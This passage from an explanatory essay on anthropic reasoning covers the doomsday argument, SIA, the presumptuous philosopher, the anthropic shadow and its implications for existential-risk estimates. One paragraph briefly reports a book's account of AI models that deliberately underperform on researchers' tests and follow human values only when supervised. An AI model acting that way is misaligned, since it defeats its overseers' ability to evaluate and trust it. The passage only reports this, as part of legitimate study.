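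Olum thinks a person's existence should count as evidence that the total number of people is large, and he describes two experiments to show why. In both, a coin toss decides whether ten people or 1,000 go into numbered rooms. In the first, the experimenter picks them at random from a very large pool. Anyone picked should strongly suspect that the experimenter needed 1,000 people, but if they then find themselves in one of the first ten rooms, the probability of that returns to 1/2. In the second, the experimenter has promised one particular person a place however the coin lands. That person should start by giving each outcome a probability of 1/2, and after seeing a low room number should be 99 percent confident that only ten people took part. Olum argues that coming into existence is like the first experiment, since the reasoning in the second works only for people with a guaranteed place,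 and there can be at most ten of them. To defend the doomsday argument, a person would have to believe that they were bound to exist and that most other people weren't.

SIA's best-known difficulty is Bostrom's case of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two equally well-supported theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. Before they can run an experiment to test the theories, a philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes the more populous theory a trillion times more probable. Birth rank can't offset this advantage, since no one knows their rank among all the observers in the universe.

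Olum accepts that the philosopher is right if the theories were equally probable before anyone counted observers, but he suggests they may not have been. If a stranger asks for a dollar today and promises ten tomorrow, most people refuse, and they still refuse if he promises ten million. They must think the promise becomes less credible at least as fast as it grows. A theory that implies a vast population might deserve a lower prior for the same reason, and that could cancel SIA's preference for it. This would save the physicists' experiment, but it would also threaten SIA's answer to the doomsday argument. If a long human future became less probable in proportion to its population, the shift towards extinction would return.

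*Is Many Likelier than Few?* (2001) examines the arguments for SIA and judges them flawed or inconclusive, so anyone who wants to reject the doomsday argument needs other grounds. Brewer and colleagues accept the argument's shift toward smaller totals. They start with the probability that a person with exactly Alice's memories, including her birth rank, exists at all, which is the same for every total large enough to include that rank. They then multiply it by the probability that Alice is the one selected from all N people, which is 1/N. Radford Neal's method uses only the first step and so avoids the doomsday argument. Brewer and colleagues reject that approach because, with the priors they use, Alice could conclude from her existence alone that life almost certainly arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets, which is the presumptuous philosopher problem again. Their own method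 avoids this problem, but it still implies that Schwarz's digit is almost certainly even.

### Observers and marbles

Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, doubts that these arguments have much to do with observers. In a thought experiment of Leslie's, three people receive emeralds in one century and 5,000 receive them in a later one. Someone who has an emerald but doesn't know the century should bet on the later one, which has a probability of 5000/5003. Burock replaces the people with green balls, three from one group and 5,000 from another. Someone holding one of the balls should bet on the larger group with the same probability, for the same reason. Similarly, the presumptuous philosopher looks just as presumptuous if the theories disagree about the number of marbles in the universe and he points out that there is a marble in the room.

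Burock thinks the real difficulty is that nobody has said how the ball, or the person, was selected. In his example, a forest contains a pack of either five wolves or ten, with equal probability. If someone has promised to show a visitor a wolf in either case, she learns nothing about the size of the pack from seeing one. If both packs live in the forest and she spots a wolf at random, it probably belongs to the larger one. Burock thinks the presumptuous philosopher's case is like the first forest, because there is only one actual universe and anyone who considers the question was certain to be in it, so SIA doesn't apply. This is the same as Olum's experiment with the guaranteed place, which Olum thinks is the wrong model.

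Leslie could welcome the comparison with marbles, since he wants people to treat their birth rank like any other evidence. The comparison doesn't refute the doomsday argument by itself, but it shows that a birth rank of 50 billion is evidence of a short future only if the person who has it could, in the relevant sense, have had a different one. Burock notes that finding herself in a red jacket gives someone no evidence if she was certain from the start to be in one, but may give her a great deal if she might have had a blue one. No known process assigns birth ranks at random.

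## What these arguments imply for estimates of existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Searches found no statement by Giraud about extinction or future generations, though they didn't cover press interviews. The closest material is the part of his book about troubling behaviour in AI systems. According to Anselin, it discusses models that deliberately do badly on researchers' tests and models that follow human values only under supervision. Giraud distinguishes autonomy in choosing means, in choosing goals and in changing one's values, and Anselin takes him to find some of each in language models. Anselin objects that "autonomy of values" sounds too human for models that Giraud also describes as simulators with no intentions of their own, but he grants that the behaviour could be equally dangerous either way.

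These concerns rest on evidence about one technology. In a doomsday calculation, such evidence goes into the prior, before anyone considers birth rank.

### Adding the doomsday shift to a risk estimate

Suppose an analyst gives a 2 percent probability to a nuclear war that ends humanity at 100 billion births, 1 percent to a pandemic that does the same, and 97 percent to a long future with 100 trillion births. Under SSA, her birth rank multiplies the odds of each disaster against the long future by 1,000. Nuclear war rises to about 65 percent, the pandemic rises to 32 percent, and the long future falls to 3 percent. War is still exactly twice as probable as the pandemic, so if she had misjudged their relative probability at the start, updating on her birth rank would not correct the mistake.

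Some existential catastrophes even become less probable. A permanent tyranny over trillions of people would destroy humanity's potential, but the total number of births would be large, so a low birth rank would be evidence against this scenario.

The calculation also gives no date. If 50 billion people have lived so far and the total will be 100 billion, 50 billion births remain. At 140 million a year, roughly the rate of recent decades, they would take about 360 years, and at a tenth of that rate about 3,600. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) does conclude that the risk of global catastrophe now exceeds 0.2 percent a year. At exactly that rate, the risk would be 18 percent per century and would reach 50 percent in about 350 years. But converting births into years requires a population forecast, which birth rank doesn't provide.

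The total number of people ever born could also be small without a catastrophe. If annual births began at 140 million and fell by 0.28 percent a year, about 140 million / 0.0028, or 50 billion, more people would be born. Births would halve about every 250 years and take some 6,700 years to fall to one a year. People might also live for thousands of years and have very few children, so that humanity had a very long future despite a small total. The doomsday argument would count against that future only if the reference class consisted of moments of observation instead of people.

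### Whether prevention is still worthwhile

Even if the doomsday argument is right, people's actions can still affect humanity's chances of survival. Suppose that, on ordinary evidence, a policy would raise the probability of the long future from 50 to 60 percent. Without the doomsday shift, that adds about 10 trillion expected births. With the shift, the probability rises only from 0.10 to 0.15 percent, which adds about 50 billion. The gain is 200 times smaller, but still as large as the number of people who have ever lived.

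The effect reverses for a danger that seemed remote. If ordinary evidence gives early extinction a probability of 0.1 percent, the shift raises it to 50 percent. A policy that halves the original figure lowers the shifted one to 33 percent, so it removes about 17 percentage points of risk instead of 0.05.

Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin, in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, agree that anyone who accepts the doomsday argument should consider possible causes of extinction more likely, and therefore more concerning. But they argue that this applies only to some causes. They rely on inflation, the theory that space expanded very rapidly early on. Most versions of this theory imply an infinite universe, which contains infinitely many civilizations, some short-lived and some long-lived. Most people belong to the long-lived ones, which cancels the evidence that a low birth rank gives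 about the fate of one's own civilization, as in Delahaye's example of the babies.

A low birth rank is still evidence about civilizations in general. If nearly all of them lasted a long time, very few people would find themselves as early as humans do now. Knobe and colleagues therefore say that people should worry more about dangers common to every civilization, but only as much as before about local bad luck. For example, the number of asteroids in a typical solar system may depend on how such systems form everywhere, so the argument makes it more probable that there are many undetected asteroids, but not that any particular one is heading for Earth. It also makes it more probable that supernovae are deadlier than scientists believe, but not that a particular nearby star is about to explode. These conclusions depend on rejecting SIA, which would also cancel the increase in the probability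 of common dangers.

### Mogensen's argument from importance

Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, replaces birth rank with importance. He measures a person's importance by the largest expected difference, good or bad, that any action open to her could make to the value of human history. An action counts even if she never takes it or it fails. His premise is that, without strong evidence, people should think it very unlikely that they are among the most important people who will ever live.

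There is reason to think people alive today are in that position. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present "the time of perils", because humans can now destroy themselves and may also be able to secure their survival by settling other planets. Leslie saw the next century and a half in much the same way, and the philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we live during "the hinge of history". Earlier generations couldn't reliably predict how their actions would affect humanity's survival, and if the danger passes, later generations will have much less at stake.

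Mogensen supposes that 10 billion people live during the time of perils and that nobody else is as important. If humanity then dies out after a total of 100 billion people have lived, those 10 billion will be 10 percent of everyone who ever lived. If the total reaches 100 trillion, they will be 0.01 percent. Being one of them is therefore 1,000 times as probable if extinction comes soon, and a person who initially gave that a 5 percent chance should raise it to 98.1 percent.

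SIA cancels the original doomsday argument, but Mogensen thinks it can't cancel this one, because other evidence has already offset its effect. SIA first favours the larger total by a factor of 1,000. The person then notes that she is "here now", at a place and time that exactly one person occupies whichever total is correct. Under SSA, this favours the smaller total by the same factor, so the two effects cancel. Being "here now" also implies that she was born before everyone who would exist only if the total is large, so learning her exact birth rank adds nothing. Mogensen considers this the flaw in the original argument. But "I am here now" doesn't imply that she is unusually important, so when she learns that she is, he treats it as new evidence for near extinction, which SIA can no longer cancel.

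His own numbers count against this last step. By then she knows she is one of the 100 billion people who exist on either hypothesis. Her chance of being one of the 10 billion important ones is 10 percent whether the total is small or large, so learning that she is important should not change her credence. Someone who rejects SIA can still use importance to argue that extinction is near, but can't combine its factor of 1,000 with the one from birth rank.

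### Doubting that the present is decisive

The argument from importance, unlike the original, assumes that people today have exceptional influence. *Doomsday rings twice* considers several ways of denying this. One is to suppose that extinction risk will never fall, so that every generation lives in a time of perils. This offers little comfort, because at 15 percent a century, the chance of extinction would pass 50 percent within 450 years and 99 percent within 3,000.

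A persistently high risk would also reduce the value of prevention. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, lists ignoring background risk as one of the errors that make prevention look too valuable. If the risk stayed at 15 percent a century, removing all of this century's risk would add only one century to humanity's expected future, because the later dangers would remain. The astronomical benefits often claimed for prevention depend on the risk falling and staying low.

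Another possibility is that risk falls for a very long time and rises again when the stars burn out. The present level of risk might then be about average, but people today would still be unusually important, because far fewer future lives would depend on overcoming those later dangers. This leaves Mogensen with the possibility that people have almost no power over the long-run future. That could be true even if the present is a decisive period, just as a herd of triceratops could do nothing about the asteroid. He leans towards this answer over accepting that the end is near, but isn't sure whether reducing extinction risk should then remain a priority.

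Another response is to doubt that the present is decisive at all. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, William MacAskill (2020) starts from Parfit's remark and argues that the present is very unlikely to be such an influential time. In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) criticizes both of MacAskill's arguments and says that his definition of an influential time is ambiguous. Mogensen's own response doesn't require denying that humanity is passing through a critical period.

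### The anthropic shadow

Anthropic reasoning could also affect the ordinary evidence behind the prior. Scientists often estimate natural risks from the past, for example by dating craters or volcanic ash. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this method makes the worst dangers look rarer than they are, because observers can only find a past that their ancestors survived.

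In their example, the chance of a supervolcanic eruption in a given period is 1/2, and humans have a 1/10 chance of surviving one. Imagine 2,000 planets like Earth. On 1,000 of them there is no eruption, and everyone survives. The other 1,000 have an eruption, and 100 still have people afterwards. Of the 1,100 planets with anyone left to study the past, only 100 have an eruption in their record. With P for the chance of an eruption and Q for the chance of surviving it,

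P(eruption | survival) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ) = 0.05 / 0.55 = 1/11

The true chance is 5.5 times this estimate. As Q approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we can't have any confidence in estimates based on history for events that would certainly have killed everyone.

"Anthropic Shadow" applies this selection effect to asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby stellar explosions and extreme solar flares. Its best example is the Toba eruption in Sumatra 74,000 years ago, which may have reduced the human population to about 1,000. The effect is weaker when the evidence doesn't depend on Earth's survival. For example, astronomers can estimate the risk of a collision with a black hole from what they know of the surrounding galaxy. The effect also has little bearing on most human-made dangers, such as nuclear war or artificial intelligence,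 because there is no long record of them to distort.

Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued in 1983 that particle accelerators were safe because cosmic rays had struck the Earth and Moon with greater energy for about 4.5 billion years without causing a disaster. Ćirković and colleagues do not find this reassuring, because nobody would have been around to notice a disaster. *A Pin and a Balloon* goes further and suggests that a sterilizing catastrophe may be long overdue, and that a small human action could therefore trigger it, perhaps through runaway global warming.

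### Thomas's reply

An online post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, had already disputed the effect, though its author was "extremely uncertain". Thomas (2024) argues the case more fully in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. He agrees with the calculation of 1/11 but denies that people should multiply the observed frequency by 5.5. The calculation starts from a known chance of eruption and predicts what survivors will probably see. A scientist instead has to infer the unknown chance from the record, and her evidence includes the fact that life survived.

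An example with 11 periods shows the difference. Exactly one period had an eruption, and life survived it. The chance of surviving an eruption is again 1/10. The scientist compares two hypotheses, one in which the chance of an eruption in each period is 1/2 and one in which it is 1/11.

| Evidence | Probability if the chance is 1/2 | Probability if the chance is 1/11 | Which chance it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
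| Life survives all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39.1% | 1/11, by about 281 to 1 |
| Exactly one eruption, given survival | 38.6% | 9.9% | 1/2, by about 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.86% | 1/11, by about 72 to 1 |

Long survival would be very surprising if eruptions were frequent, and this outweighs the effect shown in the middle row. Someone who looked only at that row would think the danger was much greater than the record suggests. Thomas compares this mistake to ignoring how common a disease is when interpreting a test result. The final ratio of 72 to 1 is exactly what one would get by counting eruptions and ignoring survival, because each eruption is equally likely to be fatal however frequent eruptions are.

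Thomas argues that survivors can still use their own survival as evidence. He imagines two characters, Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars. Jill would have existed even if an eruption had wiped out everyone on Earth, so she can treat Earth's record like any other series of observations. Jack knows the same history. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. This has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt, so Jack should trust the record if Jill should.

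Thomas applies the same reasoning to other estimates. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, a 2005 paper by Max Tegmark and Bostrom, uses the ages of planets to avoid the supposed bias. If sterilizing cosmic events were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, yet Earth formed quite late. By Thomas's account, this method implies with 95 percent confidence that such events happen on average no more than once every 2.5 billion years. He says they could have used the 13.7 billion years that have passed without one, which gives a limit of once every 4.5 billion years. He also considers a 2019 study of natural threats to *Homo sapiens* by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall. Humanity's 200,000 years of survival favour an extinction risk of one in 100 million per year over one in 14,000 by a factor of about a million, and Thomas sees no need to correct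 this for the fact that humans are the ones observing it.

His argument assumes that people should match their credences to known chances even when the outcome affects how many people will exist. He admits that this is controversial, and a follower of the doomsday argument would reject it. She would reason that a lower rate of fatal eruptions means more people still to come, so her early birth rank is evidence against a lower rate. Her estimate of the danger would therefore be higher than Thomas's. But her reasoning implies that Jill should raise her estimate too, even though no eruption on Earth could have prevented Jill from existing.
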